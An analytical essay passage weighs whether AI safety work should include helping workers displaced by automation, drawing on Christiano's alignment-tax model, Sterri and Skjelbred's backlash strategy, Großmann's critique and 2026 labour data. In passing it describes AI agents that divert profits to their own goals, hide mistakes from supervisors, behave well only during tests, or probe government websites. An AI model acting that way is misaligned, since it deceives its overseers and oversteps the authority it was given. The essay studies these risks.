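The effect shrinks quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a programme of adjustment work cuts the chance of severe disruption by 1 percentage point. Severe disruption would lower the chance of adequate AI regulation by 20 points, and adequate regulation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 points. The programme then lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points.

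The product of these probabilities cannot exceed the smallest of them. A defender of the argument could use a larger number for politics, since one percentage point of the vote can decide an election. But even if disruption were certain to prevent adequate regulation, the gain in this example would be only 0.1 percentage points.

Lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points could still be valuable. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reduction would save 1.6 million lives in expectation. Whether alignment researchers should switch to adjustment depends on how much their alignment research would achieve. Switching would do more for safety if that research would lower the chance by 0.01 points, but it would lose more than half of the benefit if the research would lower the chance by 0.05 points.

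The calculation leaves out two benefits of adjustment work. It considers only one route to catastrophe, but if disruption also increases misuse or rivalry between states, reducing it would lower the risk of catastrophe from those as well. The calculation also ignores the people who keep a job or an income because of the programme. Helping them is the best reason to have the programme, but it doesn't give alignment researchers in particular a reason to run it.

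### Anger that leads to a ban

The calculation so far assumes that disruption makes good regulation less likely, but disruption could also make it more likely. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that 37.5% of respondents thought AI threatens workers and benefits only firms. These respondents favoured taxing and regulating AI, but they also favoured restricting immigration, so a politician could turn the same fear against AI companies or against foreigners.

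Sterri and Skjelbred think unrest over automation could create the political pressure for a ban, possibly temporary, on frontier AI research. They start from a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that safety advocates should use AI accidents as warning shots to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will win enough support. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, a large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI may cause no accident until it is too powerful to stop. Mass job loss is harder to dismiss, and it would also bring in unions, small businesses and others who pay little attention to warnings about superintelligence. Workers' movements might also coordinate across borders better than a small group of AI experts.

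This works only if the job losses come quickly, because slow displacement gives people time to find other work and lets governments ease discontent with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that in the short run it might make sense to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, including labour protections and a basic income. If they are right, the adjustment work that the indirect-safety argument recommends would make a catastrophe more likely.

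The China shock gives them some support. Autor and colleagues cite research by Feigenbaum and Hall, who found that legislators from districts exposed to Chinese imports voted for more protection against imports, whichever party held the seat. Voters who lose work can evidently get politicians to restrict what they blame for it. But the experiments by Granulo and colleagues suggest that people who hear that AI will replace workers become less politically engaged with the technology, which could make a mass movement harder to start.

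Workers might also win a ban that restricts the deployment of AI but not its development. A law that stopped insurers from replacing clerks with agents would satisfy the clerks, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from training a more dangerous system. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that under a ban on deployment alone, investors would keep funding research until the ban ended, and companies would then release much more capable systems all at once. They also admit that a successful labour movement might stigmatise or ban alignment research, although it might learn to distinguish alignment research from research that makes AI more capable.

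Another difficulty is that AI could become dangerous before it has displaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that highly capable models need enormous investment, which will stop unless investors expect a profit. Companies therefore have to launch products to show that further investment is likely to be profitable, so rapid automation may well come before dangerous AI. This is only partly convincing, because a product can persuade investors long before it has displaced many workers. A company could build a dangerous system with investors' money, or with the income from a few large customers, while most clerks still had their jobs.

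Nobody can say with confidence which effect would be larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that disruption has a 40% chance of making adequate regulation 20 percentage points more likely and a 60% chance of making it 20 points less likely. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points, and the gain from the programme falls to 0.004 percentage points, or one chance in 25,000. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

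| Chance that disruption helps regulation | Expected loss in the chance of adequate regulation | Cut in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 0.02 points |
| 20% | 12 points | 0.012 points |
| 40% | 4 points | 0.004 points |
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | −4 points | −0.004 points |

At 60%, the programme raises the chance of a catastrophe. AI safety would then not be a reason to help displaced workers, though helping them could still be right.

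### Too many causes of bad politics

If alignment researchers should work on whatever damages politics, they should also work on wars, expensive housing and inflation, which make voters angry and governments unstable. Without some limit, the argument could justify a researcher leaving AI research to campaign for more house-building, which few people would describe as AI safety.

A defender can answer that automation differs from expensive housing because people may blame AI for it, so their anger bears directly on AI policy. This distinction is fair, but the more people's anger is about AI itself, the more likely they are to demand that governments restrict AI, which weakens the case that their anger makes AI less safe. If they instead blame immigrants or politicians in general, the political damage is similar to the damage inflation causes.

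A defender could also say that automation is more neglected than the other causes of bad politics, since many people already build houses and fight inflation but few are preparing for a wave of job losses from AI. That may be true, but the defender would have to show it for each kind of adjustment work. For example, neglect would be a reason to fund research on wage insurance for displaced clerks only if labour economists weren't already doing enough of it.

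Even if social disruption makes AI much less safe, alignment researchers may not be able to reduce that disruption. Colantone told Bocconi University, his employer, that firms which adopt robots tend to be successful, so they produce money that governments could redistribute and use to rebuild regional economies. Whether governments do so depends on parties, unions, employers and voters, and an expert in testing neural networks has no special influence over any of them. If 20 such experts moved to work on adjustment, they might cut the chance of severe disruption by far less than the 1 point in the example, and the figures in the last column of the table would then shrink in proportion.

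### When the argument is strong

The argument is strongest if disruption is large. If AI displaced a tenth of the workforce in three years, many more people would need help than after the China shock, and they would include lawyers and programmers who know how to get politicians' attention. Suppose adjustment work could then cut the chance of severe disruption by 5 percentage points, and such disruption would lower the chance of adequate regulation by 40 points. If regulation still lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 10 points, the gain would be 0.2 points, ten times as much as before. These numbers are also invented, and the estimate depends on the assumption that disruption harms regulation.

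Disruption can do the most harm if it arrives before safety rules are settled, while legislators are still deciding who may inspect AI systems and governments are still negotiating with one another. Once a country has working inspectors and a treaty with its rivals, an angry electorate can do less damage, although a new government could still dismiss the inspectors and leave the treaty.

The argument also requires that few people are already working on the problem. This condition is hard to meet along with the first, because mass unemployment would draw the attention of finance ministries around the world, and the work would no longer be neglected by the time the disruption was obviously large. The argument therefore supports early preparation better than a rush to help once layoffs begin. For example, specialists might design a scheme for a sudden loss of office jobs while most officials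 still think it unlikely.

### Alliances with workers' movements

Safety advocates could stay in their field and still work with people who are worried about their jobs. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that the movement is too small and insular to win on its own. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million. Jobs rank fairly high among the public's worries about AI, so a campaign that also addressed jobs could attract far more people.

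Safety advocates have traditionally feared that such a campaign, and perhaps the resulting laws, would leave out existential risk. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people care first about what they are feeling now, but "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that people can worry about both. But lawmakers have limited time and must compromise. If the industry offers generous severance pay in return for dropping safety inspections, a union may reasonably accept, because its members need the money.

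An alliance is therefore most promising where both sides want the same rule. The clerks and the safety advocates might both want the insurer to have its agent tested independently and publish the results before relying on the agent. They might disagree about a ban on replacing workers, which could protect the clerks' jobs without making any system safer.

Unions could also influence where people direct their anger. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected that the decline of unions partly explained why economic distress had helped the right. He and his colleagues were collecting data to test this. If he is right, an alliance with unions might make disruption more likely to lead to rules for companies and less likely to lead to hostility towards foreigners. But Granulo and his co-authors warn in LMU's *Perception of AI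 influences attitudes toward democracy* that heavy public emphasis on job losses can itself have harmful side effects for democracy. They suggest telling people that the future of work isn't fixed and that voters can shape it. A campaign with concrete demands could do that, unlike one that only predicted mass unemployment.

The moral objection to such alliances is that they exploit people's hardship. Whether they do depends on how the advocates act. If clerks have already lost their jobs and want limits on AI, helping them get those limits doesn't exploit them, as long as the advocates are honest about their own reasons. But opposing unemployment benefits so that the clerks stay angry enough to support a ban does exploit their suffering, and most of them would surely object if they knew.

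Sterri and Skjelbred accept that their strategy is ethically dubious but defend it as better than letting accidents happen. They say that people usually regard automation as a permissible way to harm workers, largely because it benefits almost everyone in the long run. But even if those benefits justify an employer in buying a machine, they don't justify someone else in blocking help for the workers it replaces. The strategy also aims to stop AI from advancing, so it would give up some of the benefits that are supposed to excuse the harm.

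The strategy also has a practical weakness. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that people who did nothing to prevent automation would find it hard to lead a workers' revolt against it. They suggest that some safety advocates could speed up automation while others build the coalition, but doubt that anyone could keep this arrangement secret. If unions found out, they would have good reason never to trust safety advocates again. Advocates who want a lasting alliance would do better to support relief for displaced workers openly, even if relief makes a ban less likely.

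## How far technical and social solutions depend on each other

Technical and social work on AI are also linked more directly than through angry voters. Suppose alignment researchers build a claims agent that does only what its owner intends, but it costs ten times as much to run as an agent that sometimes pursues its own goals. An insurer that buys the safe agent will lose customers to a rival that buys the cheap one, unless society stops the rival from using it. The more researchers reduce the cost of the safe agent, the less society has to do to keep insurers from choosing the unsafe one.

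In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that keeping AI under control requires both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The essay is undated, but it fits a series he was already writing by February 2016.

### Efficiency and safety

In Christiano's definition, an efficient system is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system people could build with the available technology. A safe system applies its efforts as its users would want. In particular, its users keep control of most of any money it earns or influence it gains.

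Christiano measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same work. If the cheapest claims agent costs $90,000 a year and a safe one costs $100,000, the safe one is 90% efficient. The efficiency gap is how much cheaper or more productive unsafe AI is than safe AI doing the same work. In a 2020 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, he used the term "alignment tax" for a similar idea, what is lost by insisting on aligned AI.

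He measures safety by the share of a system's output that its users can expect to keep. Suppose the safe agent costs the insurer the same as an unsafe one. The safe agent produces 90 units of value, all for the insurer, while the unsafe one produces 100 but diverts 5 to some goal of its own, such as acquiring more computing power. The insurer does better with the unsafe agent because it gets 95 units.

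Many forecasters expect AI systems to be either almost completely safe or almost completely unsafe. The model allows for this, because a 5% chance that the agent diverts everything also leaves the insurer with 95 units on average. But if an agent powerful enough to threaten everyone goes wrong, people who never bought it suffer too. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, gives an extreme example in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, in which someone could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, but the owner's risk of dying is only one in a million. Krueger would like to think he would refuse, but he expects others would have a huge incentive to accept.

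If safe AI were as efficient as unsafe AI, companies would have little reason to buy unsafe AI. If everyone refused to use unsafe AI, any difference in efficiency wouldn't matter. Otherwise, the larger the difference, the harder it is to coordinate to avoid unsafe AI. Suppose a company with safe AI earns 100 on an investment and a rival with unsafe AI earns 110. A tax of just over 9% on the rival's earnings removes its advantage. If the rival earns 1,000, the tax has to be 90%, which gives the rival a strong reason to hide what it is doing or move abroad.

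### What a tenfold advantage does in ten years

Christiano thinks there is a good chance society could handle a 10% productivity gap, but that it probably couldn't handle a tenfold one, because the advantage would compound. He estimates that a tenfold advantage would multiply its owners' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average economic growth or with the return on other investments.

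He doesn't give the growth rates behind these figures, but 3.5% and 7% a year roughly reproduce them. Wealth that grows continuously at a rate r increases by a factor of e^(10r) in ten years. A tenfold advantage raises the rates to 35% and 70%, which gives factors of about 33 and 1,100. These factors somewhat overstate the gain in influence because everyone else grows richer too. The table adjusts for this and also shows what would happen to investors in unsafe AI who began with 0.1% of the world's wealth.

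| Advantage of unsafe AI | Ordinary growth rate | Growth of the investors' wealth in ten years | Growth relative to everyone else | Share of world wealth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 1.5 times | 1.04 times | 0.10% |
| 10% | 7% | 2.2 times | 1.07 times | 0.11% |
| Tenfold | 3.5% | 33 times | 23 times | 2.3% |
| Tenfold | 7% | 1,100 times | 545 times | 35% |

At the lower growth rate, a tenfold advantage would take the investors from 2.3% to about 35% in a second decade. With a 10% advantage, even at the higher rate, they would have only about 0.2% after a century. Over that century, society would have time to notice and respond, and the technology would probably change completely.

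The calculation assumes that a system ten times as productive makes its owners' wealth grow ten times as fast, and that they reinvest everything. In practice, the owners would run short of chips, electricity or customers, which would slow that growth. The calculation is still a good reason to fear a large gap, but it doesn't reliably predict how quickly unsafe AI would take over.

Small gaps may also matter more than they appear to in the table. In a forum discussion of a 1% gap, a critic pointed out that the best product often makes a profit while the second best makes a loss. Since anyone can copy software, few companies would use a 99% efficient agent if they could copy a 100% efficient one. A defender of Christiano's view replied that a small advantage brings large profits only to a company that sells to many customers, and that such a company is easier to regulate than one that works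 in secret.

The critic also doubted that oversight could ever take so little work. A cautious supervisor might want an AI to explain every improvement it proposes to make to itself, and preparing the explanation could take more work than making the improvement. The defender suggested asking for explanations only rarely. If an explanation takes 100 times as much work as the improvement, but the supervisor asks for one in 10,000 cases, the average work per improvement rises by only 1%. This works only if the AI can predict what the supervisor would approve, and acts on that prediction when nobody asks. Getting an AI to do this is a problem for alignment researchers, and solving it would make the politicians' task easier.

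Christiano concludes that researchers should aim for safe systems that are about 90% efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society has a 5% chance of handling the gap when safe AI is 1% efficient, 10% when it is 10% efficient, and 80% when it is 90% efficient. Going from 1% to 10% efficiency adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, going from 10% to 90% adds 70, and going from 90% to 100% adds at most 20.

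Social work could also achieve more once technical work has made the productivity gap between safe and unsafe AI manageable. For example, a better treaty might raise the chance of success from 40% to 60% if unsafe AI were twice as productive as safe AI, but only from 10% to 12% if it were ten times as productive. Technical and social work can therefore compensate for each other while also making each other more valuable.

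### What Christiano means by social solutions

Christiano mentions three kinds of social solution. AI researchers could choose to develop and share safe systems, countries could agree to restrict unsafe ones, or a single careful project could stay so far ahead that it could use safe AI even if it were inefficient. He is sceptical of most of these, especially of the drastic measures that would be needed if safe AI were much less efficient than unsafe AI. But he expects some informal help, because many engineers would rather work on projects they think are good for people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage.

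The third solution becomes easier if AI goes from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks. The first developer might then gain control of the world before anyone caught up, even if it used a safe system that was a tenth as efficient and so needed ten weeks instead of one. Christiano considers such a fast transition unlikely and doubts that a takeover by one project would be desirable. People who worry about concentrated power are unlikely to see such a takeover as a solution.

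*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) suggests licences that let regulators block a deployment riskier than society will accept, and security that stops reckless people from stealing a model's weights. It also recommends that governments and companies remain able to change or withdraw a system if serious alignment problems appear later. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls technical and non-technical risk management "highly intertwined", because even a good safeguard is useless unless someone has the money and political will to apply it.

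Rules are much less effective if misaligned systems already do most of the work. Christiano asked listeners of the podcast AXRP (2021) to imagine ten bad employees for every human, rather than one bad employee in a company. He accepted that society might still find ways to thwart those systems, but thought it would be in a very bad position. Inspectors who use AI to read reports and monitor computers would be relying on the kind of system they were supposed to restrain.

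All of these measures coordinate people against unsafe AI, and none directly helps people who have lost their jobs. If the government retrains the insurer's 500 clerks, the unsafe agent is still as cheap as before. Christiano's claim that social strength can make up for technical weakness therefore gives alignment researchers no reason to work on unemployment. A researcher who left to design retraining courses would weaken the technical side without strengthening the kind of social solution he means.

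### Which help for workers also restrains unsafe AI

Some policies could help with both problems. A law that requires a person to supervise every AI claims agent would keep some clerks in work and take away much of the advantage a careless insurer gains by skipping supervision. But the relative cost of such a law grows as AI gets cheaper. If a supervisor costs $50,000 a year and an unsupervised agent costs $100,000, the supervised system is 67% as efficient as the agent alone. If the price of the agent falls to $10,000, that figure falls to 17%, and the insurer can save five-sixths of its costs by breaking the law. Christiano concludes that in the long run an efficient system can use hardly any human labour, so a rule like this would help for a while but would not make supervised systems competitive.

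Taxes on AI can help workers without making AI safer. If safe AI earns 100 and unsafe AI earns 110, a 20% tax on both leaves 80 and 88, so the unsafe system still earns 10% more. The government could spend the revenue on displaced workers, but companies would have the same reason to choose unsafe AI. A lower rate for systems that pass independent safety tests would change that, but alignment researchers would have to develop tests that companies can't cheat.

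Legal protection for employees could also help. A clerk who checks an AI agent's decisions may be the first person to notice that it is hiding mistakes. A law that protects her job when she reports this would give her some security and provide the regulator with a source of information.

Unemployment insurance, retraining and a shorter working week are among the most useful policies for displaced people, but they don't change the relative price of safe and unsafe AI. They could still make coordination easier by calming politics, as in the indirect-safety argument. They could also reduce resistance to automation, which could lead companies to deploy AI agents sooner.

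Giving everybody shares in AI companies might work against safety. Suppose eight million people without jobs each live on $15,000 a year in dividends, and an AI safety rule would cut profits and dividends by 10%, or $1,500 per person. These voters might accept the loss if they understood the danger, but they would have a financial reason to oppose the rule.

### What income support takes for granted

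Help for displaced workers also depends on AI staying under control. In the invented country where AI does most of the work, $225 billion of the government's $255 billion in revenue comes from taxes on profits, and the basic income costs $120 billion. If AI systems diverted 30% of the profits to goals of their own, the government would still collect about $188 billion, enough to pay the basic income. If they diverted 60%, it would collect $120 billion, and paying the basic income would leave nothing for schools, hospitals or police.

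Even the first case might not last. The systems could reinvest what they had diverted, and if they grew faster than the rest of the economy, a budget that balanced one year could fall short a few years later. Retraining has a similar weakness, because a clerk who learns to supervise AI agents that process claims has a useful skill only as long as the agents stop when she tells them to.

But governments can provide income support before alignment is solved. To pay unemployment benefits this year, a government needs control only over the systems in use this year, and the insurer's agent already obeys its supervisor. Alignment research on more capable systems determines whether the government can still pay benefits in a later economy that relies on those systems.

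Basic income depends more on alignment than alignment does on basic income. If people permanently lose control of the AI systems that run the economy, no basic income is secure. A country with a poor basic income can still keep its AI systems under control, unless hardship damages its politics badly enough to prevent that. Alignment research depends much more on coordination than on basic income, because a safe system protects hardly anyone if companies refuse to buy it.

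### If nobody can finish aligning AI

Christiano treats safety as a matter of degree that researchers can improve. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026), of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, objects to the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and for all. Großmann thinks waiting for such a solution could delay measures society already needs.

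His first claim is that alignment has no well-defined target. People's values conflict and change, partly because of the AI systems they use. Judging a system by its eventual effects doesn't help, because the verdict depends on when people make it. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People would probably have considered that AI aligned at the time, but if transformers later caused severe harm, they would have to call it misaligned in retrospect.

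Second, he claims that even with a clear target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. He cites mathematical proofs that checking such properties is either impossible in general or takes too much computation in the worst case. Training relies on a limited number of examples, and monitors miss some bad behaviour. Rare failures also add up. If an agent made one dangerous mistake in ten million decisions and its copies made a billion decisions a day, they would make 100 dangerous mistakes a day.

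The third claim matters most for social adjustment. Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together or through their effects on institutions. For example, a public office may cope with objections because writing one takes time. If AI makes writing them nearly effortless, thousands of people can each file a legal objection and overwhelm the office. He also cites Ensign and colleagues' research on software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra officers observe more crime there, so the software sends still more officers.

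Großmann argues that alignment doesn't carry over from individuals to groups, citing an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals better than single agents but followed the ethical principles less well. This result is suggestive, but Großmann admits that none of the group studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Some of the harm may therefore have come from faults that better alignment would remove.

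"Not solvable" is also stronger than what he shows. He accepts that researchers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions, and that worst-case proofs don't make every system hard to check. An insurer could prevent its agent from making any payment above $5,000 without a clerk's approval, and test that restriction thoroughly. Christiano's aim of 90% efficiency requires a reasonable estimate of how safe a system is, not proof of perfect safety. Even that estimate would be hard to get if the system behaved well only during tests.

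Großmann wants society to invest now in reducing harm from AI and making institutions more resilient. He says developers and public bodies should monitor AI's effects on society after its release and respond together when something goes wrong. He also wants whoever deploys an agent to stay accountable for it. He still values alignment research as a way to control risk and learn how models fail. He doesn't say how much money institutions should get, or that alignment researchers should be the ones to strengthen them.

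Resilience is a good response to failures that a society can survive and learn from. It is a weaker response to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes as wanting to stop AI development until researchers have solved alignment. If a failure could kill everyone and nobody can ever rule out such a failure, the institute could conclude that development should stop permanently. To counter that argument, Großmann would have to show that institutions could withstand the worst failures as well as the common ones.

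An essayist on a forum for effective altruists also argues that solving alignment would leave major problems, including misuse, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious, and moral mistakes that people don't recognise. The essayist argues that ordinary research won't solve all these problems in time if AI transforms the world within the next decade. Some resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and getting even one of them wrong could be disastrous.

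The essayist considers four alternatives. Researchers could look for work that would help with all the problems at once. Governments could pause AI development. People could build AI of roughly human ability, use it to work on the problems, and only then decide whether to go further. Or researchers could try to steer a future superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. The essayist prefers a pause, but doubts that anyone could achieve one and is not sure it would help. A reader objected that if people could solve these problems, AI of human ability should be able to solve them too.

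The pessimism is more convincing for moral philosophy than for unemployment. Governments already know how to replace lost income, and many have run unemployment insurance for decades. They may lack the money or the votes, but they don't need a philosophical breakthrough. So mass unemployment could be easier to deal with than the other problems on the list, though more research might not help much if politics is the main obstacle.

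Großmann and the essayist agree that alignment isn't enough. Großmann would start strengthening institutions now and keep doing so as AI changes. But the essayist thinks working on one problem at a time would be too slow if such AI came that soon, and would rather gain time to work on all of them.

### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI down could serve both aims, since alignment researchers would have longer to make safe systems efficient and workers would have longer to find other jobs. A reader of another forum essay, which called for more work on adapting to AI, compared two speeds of automation. If the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 20% to 100% over 50 years, it grows by 1.6 percentage points a year. If the same rise takes three years, the rate is almost 27 points a year. In a country with ten million workers, if jobs disappear in proportion to tasks, 160,000 jobs would be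 lost each year at the slower speed and about 2.7 million at the faster one. The reader doubted that any safety net could cope with the faster change.

A slowdown doesn't automatically help both groups, however. If AI companies stop training more capable models, insurers can still replace clerks with the agents already on sale. A law limiting how quickly insurers may replace clerks wouldn't prevent AI companies from training more dangerous models. To help both groups, governments would have to slow the development of the most capable systems as well as the replacement of workers by existing ones. The extra time would also have to be used, and legislators who ignore unemployment insurance until layoffs begin may also ignore it during a pause.

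In July 2026, AI company employees took up the question in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators may find reasons to slow AI development, but bringing them in does not by itself slow it.

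Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. This shows that a leading company can stop training when it thinks its own systems are unsafe, but getting every company to slow down is harder. Employers could also keep using existing models during the pause. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

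Hazra and colleagues have doubts about slowing AI, although they fear that automation will spread faster than people can adapt. The prisoner's dilemma they describe for watermarks applies here too, since each company does better by continuing development no matter what its rivals do. Under Christiano's model, if AI systems doubled in productivity every year, a company that paused alone would fall behind by a factor of two after one year and a factor of ten after a little over three. A pause of that length may be enough to fix a fault in one model, but setting up training schemes and finding jobs for displaced workers can take longer, so a slowdown long enough to help them would need rivals to take part.

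## How far job loss and misaligned AI have each materialised

Slowing AI for workers' sake would be easier to justify if AI were already putting many people out of work, but there was little sign of that in the United States at the end of 2026. Only 181,000 people made a first claim for unemployment benefit in the week of Thanksgiving, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The unemployment rate in November was 4%. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. But they had added an average of 86,000 a month from January to October, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

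The unemployment rate is low partly because fewer people are competing for work. The government has restricted immigration and baby boomers are retiring, so some economists think the country needs almost no new jobs to keep the rate steady. AI could therefore be replacing some workers without pushing the rate up.

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects one more year of a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which companies keep their staff but hire few new people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. For example, an insurer that buys an AI agent to process claims may stop replacing clerks who leave instead of dismissing 500 of them. The people who lose out would then be those who would have applied for the jobs.

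### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this effect in the records of the payroll company ADP. They followed firms that were ADP clients in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate the tasks, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

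Total employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if their employment had grown at the same rate as in the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025, and older workers have no comparable gap.

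The shortfall is small as a share of the whole workforce. Of every 10,000 employees in the sample, fewer than 1,000 are aged 22 to 25, and about 57% of that age group, at most 570 people, worked in the exposed occupations in 2022. There would now be about 507 of them instead of 627, a difference of at most 120 people, or 1.2% of all employees. Even this may overstate the loss, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a less exposed job lowers employment in the exposed group and also raises it in the comparison group, which widens the gap twice. Altogether, the firms employed only 1.9% fewer people aged 22 to 25 than in November 2022, although every older age group had grown.

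The firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not lose or dismiss more of them. The rate at which young workers left these jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. Kaymak (2026) found a similar pattern in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because workers in them take longer to find a new job, not because they leave their old ones faster. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, used administrative records matching employers with employees. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of early-career workers fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be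 peculiar to ADP's clients.

The best evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts requests to its Claude models by occupation and by whether users hand over a task or get help with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much people in an occupation handed tasks over to AI. The effect shrank with age. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations where people used AI more for help with tasks.

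### Remote work as a rival explanation

People can often do AI-exposed jobs from home, and remote work spread only a few years before ChatGPT. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either AI or remote work went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one estimate, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

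Remote work might hurt beginners because they are harder to train at a distance. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described in Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*, found that unemployment rose by one percentage point among younger workers in jobs that people can do remotely and fell slightly among older ones. Hiring at one large company suggested that it was willing to train beginners who would sit near their colleagues but avoided hiring those who wouldn't. The Harvard economist David Deming also blames remote work, and says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

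Remote work explains much less in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups of occupations, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

| Difference allowed for | Gap | Standard error |
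|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.7 |

Allowing for education halves the gap, the largest effect of the three factors. Once the estimate allows for all three, the true gap could be zero. The job market for graduates may have worsened for reasons other than AI. But language models may also most easily reproduce what people learn at college, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are not yet sufficient to distinguish these explanations. More and less exposed occupations also diverged during the pandemic, although by November 2022 the more exposed ones had returned roughly to their earlier relative position.

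Both studies could be right about what they measured. Lambert and Schindler looked at who gets hired, using data that end in 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people had jobs up to June 2026. Remote work doesn't easily explain why the gap kept growing so long after the pandemic, or why it is concentrated where people delegate tasks to AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the group they thought most vulnerable. They used the survey behind the official unemployment rate and selected people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher from June to August, when new graduates start looking for work, so summer 2026 should be compared with earlier summers. The rate didn't spike, and it didn't rise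 significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate but didn't change the finding. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how far an occupation allows remote work.

A graduate who hoped to become an analyst but works in a restaurant counts as employed, so occupations exposed to AI could shrink without graduate unemployment rising. The survey is also too small to measure modest changes among recent graduates precisely. But if AI had closed off most entry-level careers by summer 2026, Fairlie and Wu should have detected it.

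Other researchers have tried to estimate how much of the wider slowdown is due to AI. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, calls AI exposure an important but not dominant reason why unemployed people are finding jobs more slowly. About half of the decline in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 comes from workers less exposed to AI. According to Higher Ed Dive, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. This is different from AI replacing young workers, because employers still want beginners who have those skills.

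AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations, but nobody can yet separate its effect from those of education, remote work and a slow job market.

### Announced layoffs and firms' use of AI

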